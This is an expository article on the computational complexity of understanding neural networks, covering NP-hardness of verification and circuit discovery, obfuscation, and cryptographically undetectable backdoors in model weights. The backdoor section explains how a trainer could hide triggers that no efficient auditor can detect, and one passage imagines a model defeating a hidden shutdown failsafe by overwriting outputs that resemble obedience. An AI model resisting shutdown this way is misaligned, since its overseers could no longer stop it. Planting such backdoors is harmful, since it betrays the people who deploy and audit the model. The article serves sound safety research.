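# Can theoretical computer science give provable understanding of neural networks?

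## What provable understanding of a network would mean

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do with limited time, memory or information. A neural network is an unusual kind of program. Engineers choose its general layout, and an automatic training procedure then sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the program does well on examples. Anyone who has the weights can follow every arithmetic step of a run. But following the steps doesn't by itself explain why they lead to good answers, or show what the program would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

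In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson frames this as a question about computation. Given the weights of a deep neural network, what can one learn in polynomial time (roughly, in a feasible number of steps) beyond what one could learn from black-box access? Black-box access lets an investigator only choose inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights.

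Aaronson spent most of his career on quantum computing and now also leads a group on theory and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. He argues that alignment researchers have learned a great deal in a few years, but almost entirely by trial and error. He wants theory because he fears that methods with only this kind of support will stop working on a system far more capable than any on which people tested them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, similarly calls for formal guarantees alongside empirical observation.

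In an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Scott Aaronson said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments to make progress, because researchers need something outside themselves that can show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had its theory decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning has data but no theory that explains more than a little of its success.

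None of this amounts to a research programme. After several years on the subject, two of them at OpenAI, Aaronson says he has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only "a collection of vignettes". These include watermarks for AI-written text, hidden triggers in a model's weights, and why networks often work on inputs unlike their training data.

### Networks as Boolean circuits

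The simplest network in this literature is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and repeats with a new matrix at every layer. With three matrices the whole computation is

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)),

though most versions also add a constant at each step. Each entry of a middle layer is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the network could compute only linear functions.

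A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which works on each position separately.

Complexity theorists prefer to study a simpler object, the Boolean circuit, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes on bits. A computer stores every weight and activation as a finite string of bits, and its hardware adds and multiplies with logic gates, so any neural network that runs on a real machine corresponds to a Boolean circuit of comparable size. Neural networks can also simulate Boolean circuits, because they can compute each gate. If x and y are bits, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is their AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is their OR, and 1 − x is NOT x.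 *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) extends this approach, compiling numerical methods such as Newton–Raphson root finding into networks gate by gate. Properties that are hard to determine for Boolean circuits are therefore also hard to determine for neural networks in general.

### Easy questions, hard questions and secrets

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Polynomial growth is usually contrasted with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps for any computer to carry out.

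The question of whether any input makes a given network output 1 is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Here the proof is the input itself, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The question of whether the network outputs 0 on every input is in coNP, the class of questions whose no answers have such proofs, because a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Many safety claims have this second form, since they assert that no input leads to some bad behaviour. Computer scientists generally expect that some true claims of this form have no short proof.

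Particular claims about a network may still have a short proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that looks random but always outputs TRUE. One can prove this by trying all 256 inputs. Another proof uses the circuit's structure. The bottom half computes the exact negation of the top half, and a final OR gate joins the two, so the output is always TRUE. With 100 inputs, the first proof would be infeasible, while the second would grow only with the number of gates. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that surprising behaviour always has a checkable reason of this kind.

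To show that a question is hard, theorists use a reduction, which is a fast procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The gates above convert any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 on exactly the bit strings that make the formula true. Deciding whether any bit string makes a formula true is NP-hard, so deciding whether any bit string makes a network output 1 is NP-hard too. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Hardly anyone in the field expects P to equal NP, and unless it does, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the network question for all networks.

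NP-hardness is a worst-case claim. It means that any fast method must fail on some networks, but these may look nothing like the ones that training produces. An average-case claim covers most networks drawn from a stated distribution, such as networks with independent Gaussian weights. A trained network is not a typical draw from that distribution, so neither kind of claim automatically applies to it. The distinction between worst case and average case also applies to inputs. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that good behaviour on average gives little assurance if an attacker can steer a system into rare, unsafe states.

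Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. Modern cryptography assumes that both exist, but nobody has proved that either does, since a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

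Two toy networks illustrate Aaronson's question. The first is a single ReLU neuron that outputs 1 on a secret 100-bit password and 0 on every other 100-bit string. Its weights are +1 where the password has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and a constant sets the threshold. Finding the password with black-box access would take about 2⁹⁹ guesses on average, but someone with the weights can read it from their signs. The second network applies a one-way function to its input and compares the result with a stored value. Someone with its weights can see the stored value and tell that the network checks a password, but would have to invert the one-way function to recover a random password. White-box access can therefore give an enormous advantage or almost none, even for the same question about nearly the same behaviour.

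Knowing how a network was trained might help us understand it when the weights alone do not. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked how much this knowledge could help, and Aaronson restates the question without referring to networks. Let a long string x represent the training data and randomness, and let a much shorter string f(x) represent the trained model. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only given x. Is there always a digest of x, about as short as f(x) and efficient to compute, that would work just as well as x?

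Aaronson's candidate for a counterexample comes from RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder of bˣ on division by N. Anyone who knows x can quickly compute the remainder of cˣ for any other number c. If c is a power of b, f(x) determines that remainder, but nobody knows a fast general way to compute it from f(x). The remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) would serve as a short digest, but there is no obvious way to compute it, or any substitute, without factoring N.

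Ordinary small networks may contain no such secrets, and then the weights can be unnecessary. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated records of patients with a brain haemorrhage and planted an unusual relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They then gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, a calculation tool that exposed either the weights or only the network's predictions. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 without them.

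The task favoured black-box access because the planted relationships shaped predictions across ordinary patients, so a sensible series of test inputs would expose them. Such tests would not have revealed behaviour triggered only by a password. *Pando* (2026) proves a general bound on how much accuracy a white-box method can add when an evaluator already has a record of queries and replies and the model's own verbal explanation. If prompting alone draws out a sufficient description of the model's decision rule, no white-box method can do better.

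### What experiments on internals establish

Interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how, is currently mostly experimental. Researchers look for features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as the language of a text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. They also look for subnetwork circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. They test their proposals by intervention, changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, requires a mechanistic explanation to be local, built from parts that combine, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention.

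The resulting claims are causal and concern particular models on particular inputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that a successful edit supports a claim about the edit, but that a claim about the unedited model needs more evidence. Their clearest example is from Makelov and colleagues (2024), whose intervention changed a model's answer as a hypothesis predicted, but did so by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked a small, hand-picked sample of ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions its causal conclusions require. Two further coders found no such section in thirty papers, though they worked from abstracts and basic details rather than full texts.

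Methods that study activations describe what a model computes on a given input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) observes that they cannot expose a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to probe. Theorists hope to cover the inputs that nobody thought to try, although "a theorem about the network" could mean several different things.

### Four things a theorem could deliver

A **limit on any method** is a result stating that no efficient algorithm can answer a certain question about every network of a certain kind. The NP-hardness result above is one example. Others come from cryptography, where work on obfuscation shows how a program's workings can stay hidden from anyone who reads its code. Limits save researchers from looking for a method that cannot exist, but they do not show that any particular trained network is beyond analysis.

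One form of provable understanding is a theorem about a single network with fixed weights. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but the longest proof. A lower bound of 0% needs almost no proof but is useless. Proofs that exploit the network's structure fall between these extremes. ARC concludes from this work that a shorter proof of the same bound reflects a better understanding of the network, but doubts that the approach can work for large networks. A proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and each allowance loosens the bound.

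**An estimate with a known error** is a weaker standard than proof. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. Sampling handles rare events poorly because a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not show up in a million runs. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out ARC's goal of doing better than sampling by working from the weights. For MLPs, ARC describes an algorithm that estimates the average output over Gaussian random inputs to within a chosen error, using less computation than sampling. The error guarantee is an average over random settings of the weights, so the error could be much larger for any single network, especially a trained one.

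**A guarantee of detecting or removing bad behaviour.** The standard test case is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a secret trigger. A guarantee would have to hold against an opponent who knows the defence, which makes it the most demanding of the four guarantees and the closest to what safety requires. UK AISI lists the question of when any defence against backdoors is possible as an open problem. Detection and removal are separate aims because, as Aaronson notes, an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. His example is a shutdown command that developers hide in a model as a failsafe. The model might never find the command in its own weights, but it could still defeat it by adding code that overwrites any output resembling obedience to a shutdown order.

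### Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

Most interpretability research hopes to find explanations of real models that a person can hold in mind, such as "the bottom half negates the top half." A theorem may instead need a string of advice that lets a verifier, a fast checking algorithm, confirm a claim about the network or estimate a quantity more accurately. The advice could be billions of numbers long and meaningless to any reader.

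ARC aims for the second sort. It wants a mathematical notion of explanation so that explanations can be "found and used automatically", and UK AISI likewise asks for arguments that a machine can check even if no human can follow them. One practical advantage, according to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, is that once there is a formal definition and a verifier, finding an explanation becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective. A computer can then do the searching without anyone first having to think of the right concept.

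Not everyone agrees that this is the right bet. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* argued that learned networks probably have special regularities, and that understanding will grow by describing each of these in language that suits it, rather than by fixing in advance what counts as an explanation. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since the commenter also doubted that anyone will be able to tell an easy story about how AI systems work inside. They disagree about whether the formalism should come before the detailed study of real networks or grow out of it.

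Since late 2026, another possibility has been to have an AI system read a network's weights and describe the network in English. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of three small image generators, and it correctly named the shape each one draws. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two versions of a larger language model was the flattering one. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), from the same work, reports the reverse task, in which Astra wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. That network scored 517, while one of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training.

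When Liu and Yang took away the calculation tool, Astra's ability to read networks declined quickly with size. It recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found an interaction between two inputs in only one of three runs. In the failed runs, it correctly calculated how the network behaves near one average patient, but its description of the whole network was wrong because it extended that result to everyone else. Such a description is an explanation in the ordinary sense, but it comes with no proof or error bound, and a verifier could not check it until someone restated it as a formal claim about the weights.

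## How hard it is to answer exact questions about a network

Once someone has restated a description of a network as a formal claim about its weights, a computer still has to check the claim. Even deciding whether some input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard, as noted in the previous section. A small example shows how the proof works, and similar arguments apply to many other natural questions about networks.

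### From a formula to a network

Take a logical formula in three variables, each of which is 0 (false) or 1 (true):

(x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR z).

Each bracket is a clause. The left clause is false only when all three variables are 0, and the right only when x and y are 1 and z is 0. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of bits makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a choice exists for formulas with three terms per clause is a standard NP-hard problem called 3-SAT.

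The ReLU gates introduced earlier turn the formula into a network. The OR gate extends to three bits as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), so the left clause becomes

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

In the right clause, 1 − x stands in for x and 1 − y for y, which gives

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x) − (1 − y) − z) = 1 − ReLU(x + y − z − 1).

The AND gate then joins them:

output = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) − ReLU(x + y − z − 1)).

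This is an MLP with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the network outputs 1 exactly when both clauses hold. It outputs 0 on (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and 1 on the other six input vectors.

Longer formulas work the same way. A formula with m clauses becomes a network with m hidden neurons h₁, …, hₘ and output ReLU(1 − h₁ − … − hₘ). A computer can quickly convert a formula into weights, so a fast method for deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 would also solve 3-SAT quickly. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of only 401 neurons, with every weight 1, −1 or 0, but that network has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Seeing the weights doesn't remove the difficulty, because they encode the same formula.

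### Networks with real-valued inputs

Most networks take real numbers rather than bits, so a network built from an unsatisfiable formula can still output 1. For example, the formula made of all eight three-term clauses that use x, y and z once each, with or without NOT, is unsatisfiable because every choice of bits breaks one of the clauses. But if x = y = z = ½, the terms of every clause add up to 3/2, so every hidden neuron is 0 and the network outputs 1.

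Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had to close this loophole in order to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Their problem comes with linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, and asks whether any permitted input leads to a permitted output. To keep each input close to 0 or 1, they added a few neurons that compute

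ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. As stated, this requirement fails, because the expression is 0 at x = ½. Requiring it to equal ε does work, since for x between 0 and 1 that happens only at the two ends.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of Katz and colleagues' proof, and the conclusion stands. One gap concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the input itself as the short proof of a yes answer, without showing that some suitable input always has a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, passing on their value, and which are inactive, giving zero. Once this pattern is fixed, everything else is linear, so linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities,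 can find a suitable input in polynomial time or show that the pattern allows none.

This argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible activity patterns. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ of them, so the problem takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed bound. Most other restrictions don't help. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one of them zero.

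### Explaining a single decision

Someone whose application a model rejected may only want to know why. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses questions of this kind to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Suppose a question about decision trees is in a complexity class K₁, and the same question about MLPs is hard for a class K₂. If K₁ is strictly contained in K₂, the paper counts decision trees as strictly more interpretable than MLPs with respect to that question.

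All the models in the study take a list of bits and output yes or no. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, while a decision tree tests one input at a time and branches on its value. The results for trees cover a slightly more general kind of diagram. The table gives the complexity of each question.

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | MLPs |
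|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs settle it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Finding a small set of inputs that settles an MLP's decision means searching through the possible sets and testing each against every setting of the remaining inputs. That test alone is coNP-complete. The class #P is the counting counterpart of NP. A typical #P problem is to count the assignments that satisfy a formula, while the NP problem is only to decide whether one exists. Theorists generally believe that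 Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP and #P harder still.

Linear models are easy to handle because each input contributes to the total separately. To see whether flipping k inputs can reverse a decision, we can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would move the total towards the threshold, and flip the top k. In an MLP, the effect of flipping one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists.

Counting the inputs that make a model output 1 is hard even for linear models, but a fast algorithm can approximate their count to within any chosen percentage. Barceló and colleagues showed that no fast algorithm can do this for MLPs under standard assumptions. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, so it would solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any input makes the network output 1. Estimating the proportion of inputs that do so is much easier.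 Running the network on 10,000 random inputs will usually give the proportion to within one percentage point, although sampling is poor at finding rare cases.

The results support the belief that MLPs are harder to interpret than decision trees on all four questions, and harder than linear models on all but counting. They do not rank trees against linear models. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision tree's decision is NP-complete, even though anyone can read off the path the tree took.

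The hardness results for MLPs already hold with a small, fixed number of layers, so comparing shallow networks with deep ones required a finer tool, parameterized complexity. It involves choosing a quantity k that is likely to be small and asking whether the exponential part of the running time can depend on k alone. For example, finding k points in a graph that together touch every edge takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the graph, which is manageable for small k even if the graph is huge. Finding a clique, a group of k points that are all joined to one another, is also NP-complete, but most theorists believe it has no algorithm of this kind.

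Barceló and colleagues applied this to the question about reversing a decision, with k as the number of changes. They found that, for every t ≥ 1, MLPs with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more interpretable than those with 9t + 27 layers, so the smallest case compares 6 layers with 36. The result covers only one of the four questions and only networks whose weights have few digits. It also assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict, which nobody has proved.

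They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They measure how much computation it takes to find an answer, not whether a person could use it. A linear model with a million inputs does well on this measure even if the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision has half a million members.

### Finding subnetwork circuits

Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations inside the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find such explanations in MLPs. It defines a circuit as a set of neurons and the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one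 input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves NP-hardness by starting from the problem of finding a clique. The proof turns a graph into a four-layer neural network with one neuron for each point and edge, plus two more. The weights ensure that a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points. For k = 10 the circuit has 57 neurons, so a fast way to find it would also quickly find ten people in a large social network who all know one another.

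Circuits can still be hard to find in a network with few layers and small weights. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even if the exponential part of the running time is allowed to depend on the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit. In the construction from cliques, these quantities are either constants or depend only on k.

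They also showed that, for a given input, it is NP-complete to decide whether the output can be changed by removing at most a given number of neurons. The problem is also NP-complete if the neurons are clamped to a fixed value instead of removed, or if they are patched, which means replacing their activations with those from another input. Deciding whether the output stays the same no matter which k neurons are removed from a chosen set is coNP-complete, and counting the sufficient circuits for an input is #P-complete.

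An approximate answer might be good enough in practice, so Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximation. One allows a circuit to exceed the smallest size by a fixed number of neurons. Another allows the excess to be any chosen percentage, with more computing time for smaller percentages. The other three allow an algorithm to fail on a small number of problems, to give a wrong answer with small probability, or to run slowly on rare occasions. Finding the smallest circuit is hard under all five, whether the aim is a sufficient circuit or a set of neurons to remove, clamp or patch. But the result about percentages only rules out a fast method that works for every percentage, which leaves open a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

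Some useful questions have fast algorithms. Running the network on two sets of examples is enough to find the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in the other. Testing whether one output stays the same when neurons in a given set are removed is also manageable if that set is small, because the running time is exponential only in the size of the set.

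Adolfi and colleagues also introduced the quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. An algorithm can find one by removing neurons in a fixed order. The network works with no neurons removed and presumably fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still contain many neurons that play no part in the behaviour.

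*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), which is mainly about circuits with guarantees, gives a method for meeting a stronger condition, that removing any single neuron breaks the circuit. The number of tests grows with the square of the network's size. Removing two neurons together might still leave a working circuit, though, and each test may take a lot of computation if the circuit has to match the network over a continuous range of inputs.

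These results may explain some of what researchers see when they look for circuits. A popular algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that hardly affects the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because this algorithm runs in polynomial time, it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They also suggest that the gap between matching a network on given inputs and matching it on all inputs partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail elsewhere.

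### Restricting attention to realistic inputs

Part of the difficulty might come from inputs that would never occur. A set of pixels that settles an image classifier's decision among real photographs may not settle it once random static counts as a possible image. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied this by adding a detector, a separate model that outputs 1 on realistic inputs and 0 on all others. A set of feature values then settles a decision if the network makes the same decision on every input that has those values and for which the detector outputs 1.

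This doesn't make the questions easier in the worst case. The complexity class stays the same for MLPs and often gets harder for simpler models when the detector is an MLP. Deciding whether k changes can reverse a decision goes from P to NP-complete for both linear models and decision trees. Finding a smallest set of inputs that settles a decision becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both, whereas for linear models without the detector it is in P.

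Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model outputs yes for one realistic input and no for everything else. Then a realistic change can reverse that yes exactly when the detector accepts some other input. If the detector is an MLP, deciding this is essentially the NP-hard problem of whether any input makes a network output 1. Amir and colleagues proved that deciding whether k realistic changes can reverse a linear model's decision is NP-complete even if the detector is also linear. The model and the detector can together force a sum to equal an exact target, with one limiting it from above and the other from below, and choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given target is a classic NP-complete problem.

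In these proofs the detector can encode any formula, and a detector trained on photographs might be much easier to analyze. Some definitions of "realistic" also make the problem easy. If the only inputs that matter are a million recorded cases, one can run the network on all of them, but this doesn't show what the network does on realistic inputs that nobody has recorded.

### What hardness means for methods that work

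The main objection to all of these results is that they are worst-case claims, and so may not apply to trained networks.

The experiments in *Reluplex* give this objection some support. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity. The solver works with linear constraints and avoids guessing whether a ReLU is active unless it has to. Often, once it had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, it could handle the rest without guessing.

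On all 42 networks tested, the solver confirmed that the system never reports a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead in a specified range of situations. A different claim turned out to be false for one network: the solver found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the table of correct advice that the networks were meant to replace. (The solver used rounded arithmetic, so its positive results are not quite proofs.)

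It was less successful with a claim about distant, slow aircraft. It confirmed the claim for 41 of the networks, which took about 110 hours in total and 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. All 45 networks have the same number of ReLUs, so that number alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. They are also tiny compared with a language model, so success on them is weak evidence about much larger networks.

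Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which automated methods found circuits that were larger than necessary or failed to match the network. Those failures could equally be due to flaws in the methods. Showing that circuits in trained networks are hard to find would require an average-case theorem about the networks that training produces, and NP-hardness doesn't provide one. It also doesn't set a minimum time for any particular network, since it describes how running time grows over an infinite family of networks.

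A heuristic can therefore work well on trained networks even though the problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, a heuristic that always runs in polynomial time must give a wrong answer, or none, on more than a few networks. These could still be a vanishingly small fraction of all networks. The theorem doesn't identify them, so a heuristic's success on one family of networks gives little assurance that it will work on a new one.

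How much this matters depends on whether the heuristic's output can be checked. If a search finds an input that causes bad behaviour, anyone can confirm it by running the network, however unreliable the search was. If the search finds nothing, such an input may still exist. NP-hardness does not rule out a verifier that avoids false assurance by sometimes answering "don't know". Similarly, one can quickly check that a circuit reproduces the network's output on a given example, but there is probably no comparably quick way to check that no smaller circuit would do so.

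Many NP-complete problems have solvers that work well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues see this as a way forward. Researchers can translate the search for a small circuit on a single input into a logical formula, then run the formula through a solver that engineers have improved for decades. The version that covers all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so under standard assumptions it has no such translation.

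Worst-case results seem most relevant when someone may have chosen the weights to defeat inspection. Even then, NP-hardness shows only that hard networks exist, not how to make one. Someone who wants to hide something in a network needs a method that reliably produces hard cases, and such methods come from cryptography.

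## What cryptography says can be hidden in weights, and what a defender can still do

Cryptographers define successful hiding with a guessing game. One laboratory trains networks honestly, and another uses a procedure that leaves a backdoor in each. A coin toss decides which laboratory supplies a network to an auditor, who sees all the weights and must say which laboratory it came from. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than chance.

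In symbols, let Pₙ and Qₙ be the two distributions over networks, where n is a measure of size. The procedures are indistinguishable if, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm A, the difference

|Pr[A(network from Pₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(network from Qₙ) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the inverse of every other polynomial in n.

The definition compares procedures, because anyone can tell two particular networks apart by comparing their weights. If an efficient interpretability method reliably gave different reports on backdoored networks, an auditor could win the game by running it. A proof of indistinguishability therefore rules out every such method, including those not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold.

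### Obfuscation in a strong and a weak form

An obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites other programs without changing what they compute. Ideally, an efficient investigator could learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't also learn efficiently from black-box access. The answer to Aaronson's question of what the weights add would then be "nothing" for every obfuscated network.

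In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their argument uses a program that contains three secret strings a, b and s. On input a, it outputs b. If the input is itself a program, it runs that program on a and outputs s if the result is b. Someone with only black-box access would have to guess a to get anything useful out of it. But someone who holds the code, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and read off s. (Boolean circuits need a more elaborate version, because a circuit is too large to serve as its own input.)

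The same work introduced a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. Consider a large version of ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE because its bottom half negates its top half. Obfuscation would preserve its behaviour, but no efficient algorithm could tell the result from an obfuscated circuit that outputs TRUE for a trivial reason and was padded to the same size with idle gates. The algorithm therefore couldn't determine why the original circuit always outputs TRUE.

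An obfuscation with this guarantee hides as much as any other rewriting of similar size could. Suppose C′ is a version of a circuit C that conceals some fact from every efficient reader. If an efficient reader could extract the fact from the obfuscation of C, the same method would work on the obfuscation of C′, since no efficient reader can tell the two obfuscations apart. But anyone who holds C′ can obfuscate it themselves and then apply that method, so C′ would not have concealed the fact.

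Jain, Lin and Sahai published the first construction based on well-studied hardness assumptions in 2021, twenty years after the definition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that an obfuscator for Boolean circuits yields one for neural networks. Under these assumptions, no efficient method can uncover how some networks work. But those networks would hardly pass for ordinary ones. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the 2024 method is far too inefficient for practical use, and that its backdoors go unnoticed only if the honest networks also contain obfuscated circuits.

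### Backdoors that no efficient reader can detect

A backdoor can sometimes be hidden without obfuscation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if backdoored classifiers are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones.

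If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that the bank cannot distinguish from the original by any efficient black-box test. Without the key, even someone who reads the code cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, although they may well notice that there is a backdoor. Examples of applications altered to trigger the backdoor don't help an outsider alter a new one.

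Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability under white-box access only for two narrow classes of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. In the first, which uses random Fourier features, each hidden neuron applies a cosine to a random combination of the inputs, and training sets only the output weights. The key holder has to alter at most dᵋ of the d inputs, for any ε > 0 fixed in advance. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, or high-dimensional grids, are hard in the worst case, an assumption that also underlies much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The second class uses ReLUs, and its proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in only a few coordinates of otherwise random data, is hard.

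In both cases the auditor may see the training data as well as the weights. The company can run the agreed training algorithm faithfully and tamper only with the random numbers, so a proof that it followed the algorithm is not enough unless the proof also covers the randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. It is not known whether the white-box backdoors would survive if engineers went on to train every layer of the network, as they normally do. These backdoors are also easy to copy, since anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can alter others. The black-box backdoors are more durable, because any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged.

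### The dispute over the 2022 paper

Aaronson mentions "technical issues" with the paper, for which he credits Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa, but he does not specify them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one problem, probably among those he had in mind, and thank Christ and Gunn for it. According to the 2022 paper, altering inputs in this way requires the secret key. This is wrong for the random Fourier features construction, because someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

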